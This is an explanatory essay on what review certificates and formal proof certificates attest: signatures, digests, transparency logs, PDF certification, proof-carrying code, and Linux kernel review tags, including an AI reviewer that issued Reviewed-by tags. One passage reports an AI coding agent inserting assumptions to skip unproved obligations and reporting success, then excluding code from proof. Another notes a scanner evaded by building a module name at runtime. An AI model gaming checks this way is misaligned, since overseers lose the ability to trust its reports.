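# Human review certificates: what they attest and whether they can be sealed against later edits

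## Signatures, seals and the three things that can be edited

A review certificate is a signed statement by a named person that they reviewed a particular piece of work and reached a stated judgment. Programmers, engineers, doctors and auditors all issue versions of these under different names. The practice is old, but it matters more now because people increasingly sign for code, designs, clinical notes and proofs that an AI system produced, and the signature may be the only human contribution a later reader can find. Each certificate raises two questions: what the signer vouches for, and whether anyone can seal the certificate, meaning protect it so that a later edit is either detectable or prevented. A review certificate differs from a formal certificate, which is data that lets a program check a precisely stated property of a work without trusting whoever produced it.

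Suppose an online shop's refund program accepts returns for 30 days. On Monday an AI coding system rewrites part of the program, and a programmer, Ruth Adler, reads and approves the change. On Tuesday a colleague asks the same system to tidy the code, and in doing so it changes the return period to 90 days. The page displaying the code still shows "Approved by Ruth Adler".

Tuesday's edit changed the work but left the certificate alone. Someone could instead edit only the certificate. For example, before an audit, a manager could delete Adler's note that she had not checked currency conversion. Suppose that on Wednesday Adler notices a bug she missed and wants people to stop relying on the certificate. She can revoke it, which means declaring that nobody should rely on it any longer without erasing it, or supersede it with a newer one that points back to it. Both change the certificate's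 standing without changing the program or the text she signed.

A "sealed" certificate might mean that nobody can alter the program unnoticed, that nobody can alter Adler's words unnoticed, or that Adler can never take them back. Cryptography is good at detecting changes to the program and to her words. It is much less useful for settling whether her approval still stands, and whether she should be able to withdraw it is a policy question.

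### Tying a certificate to one version

A digest links Adler's approval to Monday's file. It is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and in practice it changes whenever the file does. SHA-256, a widely used digest function, reduces a file of any length to 256 bits, usually printed as 64 characters. For the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", the digest begins d7a8fbb3. With a full stop added, it begins ef537f25 and has no visible relation to the old one. There are more possible files than digests, so some files must share one, but no one has published a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 digest.

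That assurance depends on the hash function and can expire. ISO 32000-1, the 2008 standard for PDF files, warns against an older function, MD5, on security grounds but keeps it as the default for compatibility with old files. The weakness matters for reviews because an author who can construct two files with the same digest can submit the harmless one for review and release the other.

A digital signature brings in the signer, or more exactly the signer's key. Adler holds a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. From a digest and the private key, her software computes a value that anyone can check with the public key and that nobody can feasibly produce without the private one. For her certificate the steps are these:

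1. The software computes the digest of Monday's file and writes it into the certificate.
2. Adler fills in the rest, including the scope statement: what she checked, how deeply, and what she left unchecked.
3. The software computes a second digest, this time of the certificate's whole text, and signs it with her private key.
4. A later reader's software checks the signature against the certificate's text. Separately, it computes the digest of the file now in use and compares it with the one in the certificate.

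The finished record might look like this (the digest and key name are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Digest of the work | SHA-256, 4c1f…a92e |
| Question asked | Does the program refund only purchases made within the last 30 days? |
| Scope statement | Read all 42 changed lines and ran the existing tests. Did not check currency conversion. |
| Verdict | Yes; approved |
| Signer | Ruth Adler, key RA-17 |
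| Time | 2 November 2026, 16:10, by the signer's computer |
| Signature | Value computed with key RA-17 over every line above |

If someone changes the 30 in the file to 90, the signature still verifies because the certificate is unchanged, but the comparison fails because the file's digest no longer matches the one Adler signed. A colleague could make the comparison succeed by pasting the new file's digest into the certificate, but this would invalidate the signature, and the colleague can't make a new one without Adler's private key. Changing 42 to 47 in the scope statement also invalidates the signature. Adler's revocation on Wednesday doesn't cause either check to fail, because the certificate is still genuine and still matches Monday's file. The revocation is recorded elsewhere, so a reader has to know where to look for it.

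*Reviewed-By Trailer* (Morrison, 2026) names some of these outcomes. It is an individual proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, and is not itself a standard. Under the proposal, software should report a review as "verified" if the signature is valid and the digest matches the work, "claimed" if there is no signature or no key to check it with, and "hash-mismatch" if the signature is valid but the digest doesn't match. Morrison considers failing to distinguish the three a security defect.

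In the same proposal, however, the signature covers only the digest of the work. The verdict (accept, reject, revise, endorse or dispute) is on a separate, unsigned line. Someone can change "reject" to "accept", and the signature will still be valid, the digest will still match, and software that follows the proposal will mark the review as verified. Morrison signs the content digest so that a review survives a publisher repackaging the paper, but a signature over the whole record, including the same digest, would achieve this just as well.

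Digest comparison also can't distinguish trivial edits from important ones. The check fails in the same way whether someone corrects a misspelt comment in the refund program or triples the refund window, and it may fail when an unchanged manuscript is exported to another format. Morrison proposes that software convert the work to a standard form before computing the digest. This helps, but the check then can't detect changes to anything the conversion discards. The conversion rules therefore become part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the check to be reliable.

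*ClawXiv* (Kornai, 2026) is a design for archiving papers that people write with AI systems, in which a change to any file gives the whole bundle a new identifier. Kornai also proposes storing each paper in layers, though this part is not yet fully built. The AI system's draft is the bottom layer. Each human edit is added on top as a list of changes, which the editor signs together with the digest of the layer beneath and the time. Signing one layer does not endorse later edits. Under this scheme, Tuesday's change to the refund program would be in its own layer, visibly without Adler's signature. Kornai also insists that when a person makes only small corrections to an AI draft, their signature expresses approval, and that calling it authorship would be false.

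### Detecting an edit and preventing one

A signature makes later edits to any copy of the file detectable, but only to someone who checks the signature. Preventing edits requires control over where the file is stored, such as a server that refuses changes after approval or storage that cannot overwrite its contents. These controls bind only people who can't switch them off, and they don't protect copies kept elsewhere.

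A signature does not prevent deletion or replacement. If the colleague removes Adler's certificate, nothing remains to check. If Adler, under pressure after a run of bad refunds, signs a new certificate with a wider scope statement and Monday's date, it passes every test because she holds the key. The time in the record came from her own computer. PDF files have the same weakness because ISO 32000-1 allows the signing time to come from either a secure time server or an unverified computer clock.

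A trusted timestamp prevents back-dating. An independent service receives a digest of the document, adds the time from its own clock, and signs both, without needing to see the document itself. The result shows that the text existed by that time, so Adler cannot rewrite a certificate on Friday and get a Monday timestamp for it unless the service cheats or loses control of its key. PDF 2.0, the successor to the 2008 standard, supports such timestamps, and *Interactive features*, the PDF Association's list of corrections to PDF 2.0, describes them as establishing the exact contents of the complete file at the stated time. A timestamp helps against deletion only if somebody kept a copy, in which case it is evidence of the copy's age. It also cannot reveal that Adler obtained two timestamps on Monday, one for a favourable certificate and one for an unfavourable one, and later showed only the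 favourable one.

A public append-only log covers more of this. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies one for the certificates that websites use to identify themselves to browsers. The owner of a web address can use these logs to discover that someone has issued a bad certificate, though the logs do not prevent an authority from issuing one. According to the specification, the same mechanism could log any kind of data. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) has since set out a more general architecture for making signed statements public in this way.

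The log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. It computes a digest of each entry, joins neighbouring digests in pairs, computes a digest of each pair, and repeats until a single digest, the root, remains. It then signs and publishes the root. With H for the digest function and ‖ for joining two strings end to end:

leaf = H(0x00 ‖ entry)

node = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

The different prefixes keep anyone from passing off a pair of digests as an entry.

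Suppose the log holds seven entries and Adler's certificate is the fourth. To prove this, the log supplies three digests: one for the third entry, one for the first two entries combined, and one for the last three combined. The reader computes the digest of Adler's certificate, joins it with the first supplied digest, and computes the digest of the pair. The reader then does the same with that result and the second digest, and again with the third. If the final digest matches the published root, the certificate is in the log.

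Each supplied digest takes the reader up one level of the tree, and each level has about half as many nodes as the one below, so the length of the proof grows with the logarithm of the number of entries. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 19.9, so a log of a million certificates has 20 levels above its entries. Its proof needs at most 20 digests, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Two million entries would need one more digest.

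A related proof links an old root to a new one, which lets outsiders check that the log is append-only. A reader who saved the root when the log held four entries needs just one further digest, covering entries five to seven, to check the root for seven. The old root joined with that digest must yield the new root. An operator who had dropped or altered any of the first four entries could not feasibly find a digest that produced the new root. In general, such a proof takes at most one digest more than the number of levels, so at most 21 for a million entries.

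With Adler's certificate in a log like this, the colleague can still delete the copy stored beside the code. If the log's operator removed the entry, anyone who had kept an earlier root could detect the removal. A rewritten certificate is added as a new entry, visibly later than the original. A revocation is also added as an entry. Morrison handles withdrawal on the same principle. The reviewer publishes a dispute against their own earlier review, and the earlier signature stays.

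Readers still have to trust somebody, because a dishonest log operator can show one history to Adler's employer and another to an auditor, each consistent in itself. Laurie and colleagues therefore treat every log as a trusted third party. The 20 digests prove that an entry is present, but not that no later entry revokes it. To check that a review still stands, a reader must search the rest of the log or rely on someone who does.

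### PDF certification, where the signer chooses the exceptions

Many documents need some changes after the first signature. A second party signs, or a client fills in a date. The PDF format lets the first signer provide for this. ISO 32000-1 distinguishes approval signatures, of which a document can carry several, from the certification signature, of which it can carry at most one and which must come before the others. Adobe's *Certificate based signatures*, a help page for the Acrobat program, describes certifying as approving the content and specifying which changes are permissible afterwards. The standard offers three levels:

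| Level | Changes that leave the certification valid |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 (the default) | Filling in forms, adding pages from the document's own templates, signing |
| 3 | Everything at level 2, and also adding, editing or deleting comments |

The mechanism works because a program can save changes to a PDF by appending them to the end of the file, leaving the earlier bytes unchanged. The signature covers a stated range of those bytes. A reader's program recomputes the digest over that range, recovers the document exactly as the signer left it, compares it with the current version, and checks whether the chosen level permits each difference.

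The standard calls this modification detection and prevention, and treats the two separately. Detection is always available. Prevention also requires the file's list of permissions to point to the certification signature. Programs that follow the standard then refuse the forbidden edits, but other programs can still make them. Certifying a document at level 1 therefore seals it in the sense that later edits can be detected, but it prevents those edits only in programs that follow the standard.

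Even detecting a forbidden edit is hard, because judging whether a difference is allowed takes far more software than comparing two digests. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum found that 24 of the 26 PDF applications they tested could accept a certified file after a forbidden alteration (*Two new attacks break PDF certification*, 2021). Programs can also wrongly reject a file. In slides from a September 2025 talk, the PDF Association described a level 1 file that viewers flagged as invalid after someone added a valid timestamp, although the file complied with the European rules for PDF signatures. A signer who selects "no changes" is relying on a definition of "change" that specialists were still correcting in 2025. The PDF Association's corrections to PDF 2.0 address the ambiguity for one related setting, the lock that a signature can place on a document. Under those corrections, updates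 that add only timestamps or the data needed to validate signatures do not count as changes.

### What a valid signature leaves out

Suppose every check on Adler's certificate succeeds: the signature is valid, the digest matches the file in use, a timestamp confirms the hour, and a search of the log finds no revocation. A reader then knows that someone with her key signed these words about this file. How sure the reader can be that it was Adler depends on how well she guards the key. The reader can't tell from the record whether she spent two hours or ten seconds on the 42 lines.

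A certificate can include the reviewer's own account of how careful the review was. Crev, an open-source project for sharing reviews of software packages, has fields for thoroughness and understanding in its signed records. In the sample record on the project's page, the reviewer enters "high" for both and comments, "I'm the author, and this crate is trivial" (a crate is a package in the Rust programming language). That disclosure is useful to a reader, but the entries are self-reported, and the signature would still verify if they were false.

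Adding more signatures changes little. Morrison allows witnesses to sign alongside the reviewer, but acknowledges that they attest only to having seen the review take place, not to its merit, and that nothing in the format prevents a bribed reviewer from signing. Kornai similarly concedes that ClawXiv's signing procedure "cannot substitute for good faith". A program that receives a formal certificate can repeat the check itself, but from Adler's certificate it can repeat only the arithmetic that ties her words to the file, not the reading she did on Monday.

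## Formal certificates for code and what they prove

Sorting is a simple case in which a program can check a result without trusting whatever produced it. Namjoshi and Zuck's *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* opens with this example. If a sorting program receives the list 30, 10, 20 and returns 10, 20, 30, the output is correct because its numbers never decrease and it is a rearrangement of the input. One pass through the output is enough to check the order, but checking for a rearrangement takes more work. A faulty program could return 10, 10, 10, which is in order but has lost 20 and 30, and checking for such losses from scratch is about as hard as sorting the list again.

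The sorting program can save the checker this work by also returning a permutation, which records where each number came from. Here it is 2, 3, 1, because 10 was in position 2 of the input, 20 in position 3 and 30 in position 1. The checker looks up each position, confirms that the number there matches, and ticks the position off. If a faulty program returned 10, 10, 10 with the record 2, 2, 2, every lookup would match, but the checker would find position 2 already ticked. The checking time grows only in proportion to the length of the list.

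Namjoshi and Zuck describe such schemes with a checking function V, which takes an input x, an output y and a certificate w. Write ψ for the specification, meaning the set of input and output pairs that count as correct. The checker is sound if, for every x, y and w:

V(x, y, w) = true ⇒ (x, y) ∈ ψ

Because this covers every possible w, including forged ones, no certificate can make a sound checker accept a wrong answer. A checker that rejects everything is also sound, so a useful scheme should also accept as many correct answers as possible.

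Nothing in V refers to the program that did the sorting, so one checker works for every sorting program, whether a student or an AI system wrote it. The checker is short enough that Namjoshi and Zuck could verify it formally. The same approach saves a lot of work on compilers. In one project, proving a 1,000-line compiler transformation correct took about 10,000 lines of proof and more than a person-year. In another, making the same kind of transformation produce a certificate on each run took 200 extra lines and three person-weeks. However, each certificate covers only one run.

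### Proof-carrying code

A certificate that covers every run has to include a proof about the code itself. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, worked out how someone could safely run a stranger's program on this basis:

1. The consumer, who will run the program, publishes a safety policy. It sets out what a program may do, such as which memory it may read, and what must be true when it starts and finishes.
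2. The producer writes the program, proves that it obeys the policy, and sends the program and proof together.
3. From the program it received, the consumer's software computes a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
4. The consumer's checker confirms that the supplied proof proves this formula. The consumer can then run the program any number of times without further checks.

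The producer has to find the proof, which may take computationally intensive analysis or human help, whereas a basic version of Necula's proof checker needs only a couple of pages of code. Skipping checks while the program runs also saves time. Necula's hand-written filters for network traffic ran ten times faster than equivalent filters that the operating system interpreted.

The third step ties the proof to the program, as a digest does for a review certificate. If someone edits the program, the consumer's software computes a new formula, and the old proof will usually fail to prove it. If the old proof still works, the edited program is also safe. Necula therefore calls these programs tamper-proof, in the sense that either the check detects an alteration or the alteration is harmless. A digest comparison can't distinguish harmless edits from harmful ones. However, an edit can break the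 proof even when the program remains safe, and the producer then has to find a new proof.

No step requires a signature. Necula considered having trusted people or compilers sign code, but called this "weak because of its dependency on personal authority", since trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously.

Necula's main example is an assembly-language function that adds up the integers in a list. The proof establishes that the function reads only permitted memory and that, if it finishes, it returns an integer. It does not establish that the integer is the sum. A function that always returned zero or never finished would satisfy the same policy. This was enough for Necula's purpose of protecting the host system, but a reader who saw "certified" next to a function named "sum" might easily assume that the function had been proved to add correctly.

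Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes a related certificate for single actions by AI agents, such as approving an invoice. The agreed condition becomes an expression that equals zero when the condition holds and is positive otherwise. Suppose a refund must equal the price paid and must go back to the card that the shop charged. The expression could be:

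(refund − price)² + (card refunded − card charged)²

Squares are never negative, so the total is zero only if both differences are zero. The agent attaches a short cryptographic proof that the total is zero, and in some versions the recipient can check the proof without learning the card number.

### A purity certificate that is also signed

McCann (2026), in *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors*, combines a signature with a check that anyone can repeat. The paper concerns a platform that runs multi-step tasks involving AI models, where a small program called an executor handles each step. The executor should only describe the actions needed, such as sending a web request, and leave a central interpreter to check permissions, carry out the actions and record them. An executor that could open a network connection itself could bypass those controls.

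The platform used to scan executors for forbidden calls, but an author could evade the scan, for example by assembling the name of a networking module from two strings at runtime. McCann's new design instead compiles executors to WebAssembly, a portable program format in which a module can call outside functions only if its file lists them as imports. The platform accepts an executor only if every import is on a whitelist. Whitelisted functions either handle data or add a description of a requested action to the executor's output. "Pure" here means that all of an executor's imports are on the whitelist, so a program can check purity by reading only the imports.

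The certificate has four fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Artifact hash | SHA-256 digest of the executor |
| Proof hash | SHA-256 digest of the "purity proof", which lists the imports, classifies each one and gives the conclusion |
| Signature | The certifier's signature over the two digests |
| Metadata | The certifier's identity, the time, and the versions of the whitelist and certificate format |

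When the platform loads an executor, it makes six checks and stops at the first failure:

1. The signature is valid for the digests of this executor and this purity proof.
2. The executor's digest matches the certificate.
3. The purity proof's digest matches the certificate.
4. The imports in the executor's own file match those in the purity proof.
5. Every import is on the current whitelist.
6. The purity proof's conclusion is "pure".

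McCann proves that a valid certificate for one executor cannot be transferred to a modified one, and puts the chance that the two executors share a digest below 2⁻¹²⁸. The same argument ties Adler's approval to Monday's file.

The check takes tens of microseconds. McCann's detailed measurements give medians of 49 and 53 microseconds for two full-size executors and 11 for a minimal one, over 50 runs each. The paper's abstract gives 39–42 microseconds and doesn't explain the difference.

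Anyone who has the executor and the whitelist can perform steps 4 and 5 without the signature and get the same answer. The signature adds evidence that the holder of the certifier's key approved this exact file, so it blocks changes that the import check would allow. For example, if someone corrected an arithmetic error in an executor, it would still be pure and have the same imports, but the old signature would no longer match.

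McCann warns that a thief with the certifier's key could sign any program as pure and bypass the check entirely. This seems overstated, because steps 4 and 5 of the published algorithm would still reject an executor with a forbidden import. The thief could admit only pure executors that the certifier had never approved. The key matters more to a partner company that receives the certificate and purity proof without the executor, because the company can't read the imports and has to rely on the certifier.

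The signature doesn't cover the metadata, so someone could change the recorded time or the certifier's name without invalidating the signature. Morrison's proposal for signed reviews has the same weakness because it leaves the verdict unsigned.

One whitelisted function, "log", sends text chosen by the executor to the platform's log. McCann classifies it as pure, although the paper's definition of a pure function rules out communicating anything to external systems. People can disagree about whether logging counts as external communication, but the check only establishes that "log" is on the list. For now, human reviewers have to check whether the code behind each listed name is harmless. McCann acknowledges this and suggests restricting that code automatically in future.

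### What the checker itself depends on

McCann's trusted base has five parts: the software that runs WebAssembly, the code of the whitelisted functions, the whitelist, the load-time check and the central interpreter. It no longer includes the executors that the platform compiles this way. Before the change, it included about 37 executor modules with 17,000 lines of code, plus any that outsiders might add later.

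The saving can be much larger. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes proofs about software libraries. These proofs typically run to about 600,000 lines but need essentially no manual review, because the proof checker Rocq verifies them. People still have to examine the exact statements proved, and to trust Rocq and the compiler, operating system and hardware beneath it. The statements cover only the library calls that one test program makes, so a program that uses the library differently gets no guarantee.

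Checkers have bugs as well. In Lean, another proof checker, a proof is accepted only if it passes a small core called the kernel. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that a soundness bug in the kernel would let someone produce an accepted proof of "False", from which any other statement follows. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) reports that Lean's developers fixed one soundness bug that an OpenAI model had helped to find, and later three more found through adversarial testing by AI. An OpenAI agent had used one of those three to prove "False" in two different ways.

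A checker can also be open to attack. *Keel* (2026) presents a checker for proofs about small programs that run inside an operating system's kernel, and reports several bugs in an earlier checker for the same job. With the earlier checker, a certificate of only 180 bytes could trigger a memory error in the kernel. The paper proves the new checker sound and also tests what the proof takes for granted, including the C compiler, by running about 64 million certificates through the checker without a crash.

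One remedy is to run a second, independently written checker on the same certificate. This works because the certificate depends on the specification, not on any particular checker.

Even a perfect checker usually examines source code or a mathematical model, while the computer runs machine code. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that if a compiler silently mistranslates verified code, the guarantee is lost and neither code review nor formal verification will catch the error. It also describes soundness bugs in commercial tools that engineers rely on to sign off hardware designs.

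### Correct proofs of incomplete specifications

Suppose the AI system that rewrote the online shop's refund program also supplied a proof that the program refunds only purchases made within the last 30 days. A sound checker would reject Tuesday's change to 90 days, because no valid proof exists for the changed program. But a program that never refunds anybody also satisfies this specification. The shop would need to specify that eligible customers get refunds, how much they get, and whether the 30 days run from purchase or delivery. The check would still succeed if the shop left out any of these requirements.

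*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a larger project in which AI coding agents, supervised by a human, wrote most of a collection of security software totaling about 78,000 lines. The code is in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for formal proof. The tool GNATprove proved all 49,280 proof obligations, which are individual statements such as that a particular addition can't overflow. For a few components, including the AES encryption family, it also proved that the code computed the intended function. For the post-quantum encryption schemes and the network protocols, it ruled out errors such as overflows and out-of-bounds reads but did not show that the results were correct.

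Two defects survived, one of them in FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The agent's code encoded two bits per coefficient in every version of the scheme, which is correct only for the smallest version. GNATprove found nothing wrong. The smallest version passed the official tests, which compare outputs with published answers, but the tests for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

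The other defect was in SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. Each session key should come from a digest of four values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them:

Correct: HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)

Agent's version: HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id)

All the proofs required for SSH succeeded because none of them concerned the order. The opening exchange with another computer also appeared to work, since it depended only on H. But the first encrypted packet failed when Philipp tested the software against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. In both cases, evidence from outside the project exposed the defect. An agent that writes both a program and its specification can put the same misreading into each, and the proof will still succeed.

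The agent also tried to avoid difficult proofs. When it couldn't prove some obligations for another encryption scheme, it inserted a command that made GNATprove assume them, and reported success. The supervisor noticed and banned the practice. Later the agent excluded pieces of code from proof. Philipp couldn't ban this outright because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to be left out of the proof.

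A formal certificate therefore needs to list its assumptions. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) accepts a Lean certificate only if the kernel approves it and a separate audit finds no unproved gaps or undeclared assumptions. *StatClaim* (Manathunga, 2026) does something similar for the statistical design of studies. The software prints the assumptions next to each claim and grades the evidence as proved, conditional, cited or merely declared by the author. In one example, it verifies an error bound for a trial with fixed group sizes, but marks the claim as unresolved if the researcher changes the plan so that the stopping time depends on the data. These reports resemble the scope statement in a review certificate, except that a program fills in much of the content.

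In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for 500 real software issues and tested an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, on them. About a quarter of the fixes that passed every hidden test still broke the formal specification on some input. Giving the model a correct specification raised its success rate from 85.0% to 95.1%. Asking it to write its own specifications gave no improvement, and only 56% of those it wrote passed an audit by other AI systems.

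The usual fault was to specify only part of the required behaviour. In one of the 500 issues, a plotting library drew its frame too small and cut off part of the graph. The specification for the fix requires that the frame contain every point and that each side touch at least one point. Without the second requirement, a frame a thousand times too large would pass. Ma and colleagues checked their own specifications with several kinds of tests and audits, but state that nothing can guarantee that a formal specification matches an intention expressed in ordinary language.

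Published standards don't remove the problem either. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents build verified checkers. Human and independent reviews of the specifications found real defects, including some in the published standards.

### Which judgments stay with people

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) asks what evidence a person should have before releasing software that an AI agent wrote and tested. It identifies four possible failures. The specification may not capture what people need, the program may not meet the specification, the tests the builder sees may cover too little of the specification, and the real environment may differ from the assumed one. Verification addresses whether the program meets the specification, and hiding some tests from the builder helps with coverage. The other two problems require human judgment and experience from actual use.

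Their experiment used tests, not formal proofs. An AI builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote three small Python services five times each, along with its own tests. Separate AI verifiers then wrote more tests without seeing the builder's conversation. The researchers measured the quality of the tests using 46 versions of the services, each with one small deliberate error. They registered their two main hypotheses before running the study.

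| Who wrote the tests, and from what | Faults detected |
|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% |
| Fresh context, same model, specification only | 90.6% |
| Fresh context, same model, specification and code | 93.7% |
| Fresh context, same model, specification first and then code | 95.4% |
| Model from another provider, specification first and then code | 85.1% |

The verifier in the 95.4% condition did better than the builder on 11 faults and worse on one, with 34 ties (p = 0.006). There was no difference on the equipment-loan service. The builder's programs were correct every time, so its weakness was incomplete testing. For example, a payment service uses a key to recognise a repeated request and avoid charging twice. The builder correctly tied these keys to the user but never tested this, so its tests missed a faulty version that tied them to the login session. The result for the other provider's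 model is hard to interpret because the study compared only one pair of models, and one may be better at the task.

The study's testing software also had a bug. It ran every test without arguments, so any test that needed them failed, even on a correct program. The bug accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that the researchers had counted as invalid. If the failures had decided releases in the 95.4% condition, they would have blocked 14 of 15 correct programs. Fixing the bug reduced that number to 8, and it fell to 2 when the researchers also excluded tests that demanded something the specification didn't. In one run, the builder identified the missing arguments and left its correct program unchanged.

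Sion and April reserve two judgments for people. Before anyone writes code, a person approves a "Verification Contract" listing what the software must demonstrate, and so judges whether the specification captures what people need. At release, a person decides whether to accept the risks that the verifier lists as unchecked. Sion and April argue that giving the builder either decision would amount to letting it certify itself. Their sample contract includes the question of whether an administrator may read every user's documents, which none of the AI verifiers in the experiment raised. The experiment produced no contracts or release reports, so it offers no evidence about how well people make these two judgments.

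A project on the Asterinas operating system kernel divides the work in a similar way. In *KVERUS*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to generate proofs for 23 functions in the kernel's memory-management code. The Verus verifier checked whether each proof was valid, and Asterinas developers decided whether to include it. People had to repair some specifications that were wrong.

### Formal and review certificates compared

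The table compares Adler's certificate with a proof that the refund program obeys the 30-day rule.

| Question | Adler's review certificate | Formal certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Can a stranger repeat the check? | Only the signature and digest checks. Testing the verdict takes a new review. | Yes, given the program, specification, proof and checker |
| Does its force depend on who signed? | Yes, on their skill, care and honesty | No |
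| What is in the trusted base? | Adler, her key, and the digest and signature software | The specification, the checker, and the compiler and computer that run the program |
| What does an edit to the program do? | Any edit makes the digest comparison fail | The old proof fails unless it also works for the edited program |
| Can it become wrong, or only irrelevant? | It becomes irrelevant if the program or policy changes. The verdict may also turn out to have been wrong from the start. | It becomes irrelevant in the same way. It is wrong only if the checker accepted a bad proof. |

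McCann's certificate belongs in both categories because anyone can repeat its import check, regardless of who signed it, and its signature ties approval to one exact file, as Adler's does.

The certificate's independence from its signer has a practical limit. A customer who can't read the formal specification has to ask someone whether it expresses the shop's return policy. The answer is a review, and its value depends on who gives it. But the reviewer may have far less to read, because the specification can be a few lines long even when the program and proof run to thousands.

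If the shop shortens its return period to 14 days, both certificates remain accurate about the 30-day rule, but neither shows whether the program follows the new policy. Now suppose someone finds a refund for a purchase made 45 days earlier. If the file hasn't changed, the most likely explanation is that Adler's verdict was wrong when she signed it. With a formal certificate, one would instead look for the error in the trusted base. The server's clock may have been wrong, the compiler may have mistranslated the program, or the checker may have a bug.

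McCann's certificates can also fail when the definition of "pure" changes. If the platform's owners discover that a whitelisted function is unsafe and remove it from the whitelist, step 5 will reject every executor that imports it, including ones that passed the day before. This effectively revokes all of those executors' certificates at once, but the paper specifies no way to revoke a single certificate.

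A valid proof can stop passing when the checker changes. In six months, the Asterinas developers had to update their verification code eight times to keep up with new versions of Verus. Anyone who wants to repeat a check years later should therefore keep the version of the checker that first accepted the proof, along with the program, specification and proof.

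## Code review approvals in Linux and on hosted repositories

Few programs come with a proof of correctness, so the usual evidence that a change is sound is that it passed some tests and a colleague approved it. The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system on most web servers and all Android phones. Its developers have written down what such an approval means, and in 2026 they had to decide whether an AI system could give one.

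Kernel developers email their changes to public mailing lists as patches, which list the lines to remove and add. Maintainers, who each look after one part of the kernel, collect the patches they accept and pass them toward Linus Torvalds, who has the final say. Along the way a patch gains tags, single lines such as "Reviewed-by:" followed by a name and an email address. Corbet (2007) pointed out in *RFC: reviewer's statement of oversight* that Reviewed-by had begun to appear on patches before anyone had discussed what it meant.

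### What a kernel reviewer vouches for

The definition is now in the Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches*. Anyone who gives a Reviewed-by tag states four things:

1. They have carried out a technical review to judge whether the patch is appropriate and ready for the main kernel.
2. They have sent any problems, concerns or questions to the submitter and are satisfied with the response.
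3. They believe that the patch is, at this time, a worthwhile change and free of known issues that would argue against including it, although it might still be improved.
4. They believe the patch is sound but, unless they state otherwise elsewhere, do not guarantee that it will achieve its purpose or work properly in any given situation.

The first two clauses cover what the reviewer did, and the other two cover what the reviewer believes. If someone finds a serious bug a year later, all four can still be true, provided the reviewer did the work and didn't know about the bug. Ruth Adler took a bigger risk when she approved the refund program, because she answered yes to a question about what the program does. A single refund on day 45 could show that her answer was wrong.

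A careless reviewer will know of fewer issues, which makes the third clause easier to satisfy. Only the first clause guards against this, and it sets no standard of thoroughness. According to the documentation, the tag informs maintainers of the degree of review, but it contains only a name and an email address, so maintainers have to judge the degree from what they know of the reviewer.

A Signed-off-by line concerns the right to submit code. A developer who adds one accepts the Developer Certificate of Origin, certifying either that they wrote at least part of the contribution and may submit it under its open-source licence, that it builds on earlier work whose licence allows this, or that they received it from someone who had certified it and have not modified it. People who pass the patch along add their own lines, so the lines in order show its route into the kernel. The certificate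 does not require the signer to have looked for bugs. The signer also agrees that the project may keep the record, including their personal details, indefinitely.

Acked-by is a less formal approval, often from the maintainer of the affected code, and it may cover only that maintainer's part of the patch. The person merging a patch sometimes writes this tag on someone else's behalf after reading an email such as "yep, looks good to me". According to the change log of the Linux kernel documentation's *submitting-patches.rst*, the project introduced an optional suffix for Acked-by in January 2025. The suffix is a short note after a # sign and is the closest the tags come to a scope statement.

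### Carrying an approval to the next version

Patches often go through several versions before a maintainer accepts them. Kozlowski (2020) added a rule to the documentation that a patch's author should copy any Reviewed-by and Tested-by tags into the next version unless the patch has changed substantially. In that case, the author should remove the tags and should usually mention the removal in the list of changes between versions.

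The author decides what counts as "substantially", and has a reason to keep the tags, because a tag from a respected reviewer makes acceptance more likely. The main safeguard is that authors are supposed to copy earlier commenters on each new version, so reviewers can object if their tags were wrongly kept. A note about a removed tag goes below a line of three hyphens, and the software discards everything below that line when the patch enters the kernel's permanent history. Later readers of that history can see which approvals survived, but have to search the mailing list archives to learn which ones the author dropped.

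Reviewed-by tags have no digital signature. The patch's author pastes them in, and the evidence that a reviewer gave one is an email in a public archive.

Adding or removing a tag becomes impractical once a maintainer merges the patch. Git, the system that stores the kernel's history, records each change as a commit and computes a digest that covers the files, the message with its tags, and the digest of the previous commit. Changing a tag would therefore change the digest of that commit and of every later one, and anyone with a copy of the history could detect it. A reviewer who later realises they were wrong can write to the mailing list or send a corrective patch, but their name stays on the original commit.

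### An AI system gives the tag

In *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, Gushchin (2026) announced an AI system that reviews every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list and several others. Google, Gushchin's employer, pays for the computing. The software is open source and belongs to the Linux Foundation, but the public service runs on Google's proprietary model Gemini 3.1 Pro.

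In May 2026 Sashiko began replying to some patches with a Reviewed-by tag in its own name when it had found no problems. Gushchin wanted maintainers to know whether a review had finished without having to check the website, and had asked the maintainer concerned before turning the feature on. Kozlowski, the maintainer who had written the 2020 rule, demanded that Sashiko stop adding the tags in *Stop false review statements* (2026).

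Kozlowski argued from the documentation's wording that a tool can't offer the tag. The reviewer's statement begins "I state that", and a tool can't state anything. The documentation calls the tag a statement of opinion, and a tool has no opinions. The documentation also allows any interested "reviewer" to offer the tag, and in ordinary English a reviewer is a person. Kozlowski also thought Sashiko's reviews were poor, but considered this less important.

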